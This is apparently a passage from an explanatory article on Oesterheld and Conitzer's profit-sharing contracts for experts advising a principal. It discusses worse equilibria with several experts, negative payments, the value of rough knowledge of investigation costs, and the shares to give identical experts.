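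### Which equilibrium, and who bears the losses?

The bound applies to the equilibrium that is best for the principal. With one expert this hardly matters, but with several there may be much worse equilibria. Suppose the tests and the market study were useful only together, and each cost a little. If Expert 2 does nothing, Expert 1 would waste money by running the tests, and if Expert 1 does nothing, Expert 2 would waste money on the market study. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to do nothing, in which case the firm loses almost the entire value of the best plan.

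Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that if an equilibrium breaks the bound, every expert would be better off under the best plan, so they would all have reason to avoid that equilibrium. But the best plan may not be an equilibrium itself, so the experts can't necessarily move to it.

The payments can also be negative. The firm measures profit against the licence's 4 million, so a failed launch counts as a loss of 4 million and each expert owes 1.33 million. An expert with limited funds can't pay that, and the law may protect him from having to. In some situations, an expert may find evidence that every action will lose money and want to withdraw from the contract.

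Oesterheld and Conitzer say that these concerns don't arise if the principal can always secure a payoff of zero. The firm can do this by licensing, so neither expert expects to lose money when the firm follows honest advice. But a launch can still fail, and each expert would then owe 1.33 million. If the firm added 1.33 million to each payment to prevent this, it would spend an extra 2.67 million on information worth 0.70 million.

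### What the firm gains from knowing more about costs

Even rough knowledge of the costs helps. With a single expert who has a share s, the firm is sure to keep at least (1 − s) times the largest value of

profit − cost/s

that any investigation offers. If the firm knows that the best investigation costs at most 1% of the profit it brings, a share of 0.1 guarantees it 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of that profit. Without this knowledge, it would have to give him half.

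Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider the case where all experts can make the same investigations at the same cost. They assume that either the evidence the experts collect is useless unless it is complete, or the principal could do without some piece of it. With two experts, the best shares of the profit are then 0.4 and 0.2, and the limit on regret falls from 67% to 60% of v. The principal pays two identical experts differently because one investigation may be enough. A share of 0.4 persuades one expert to investigate at a cost that a third of the profit wouldn't cover, but offering 0.4 to both would give away too much of the profit if the information turned out to be free.
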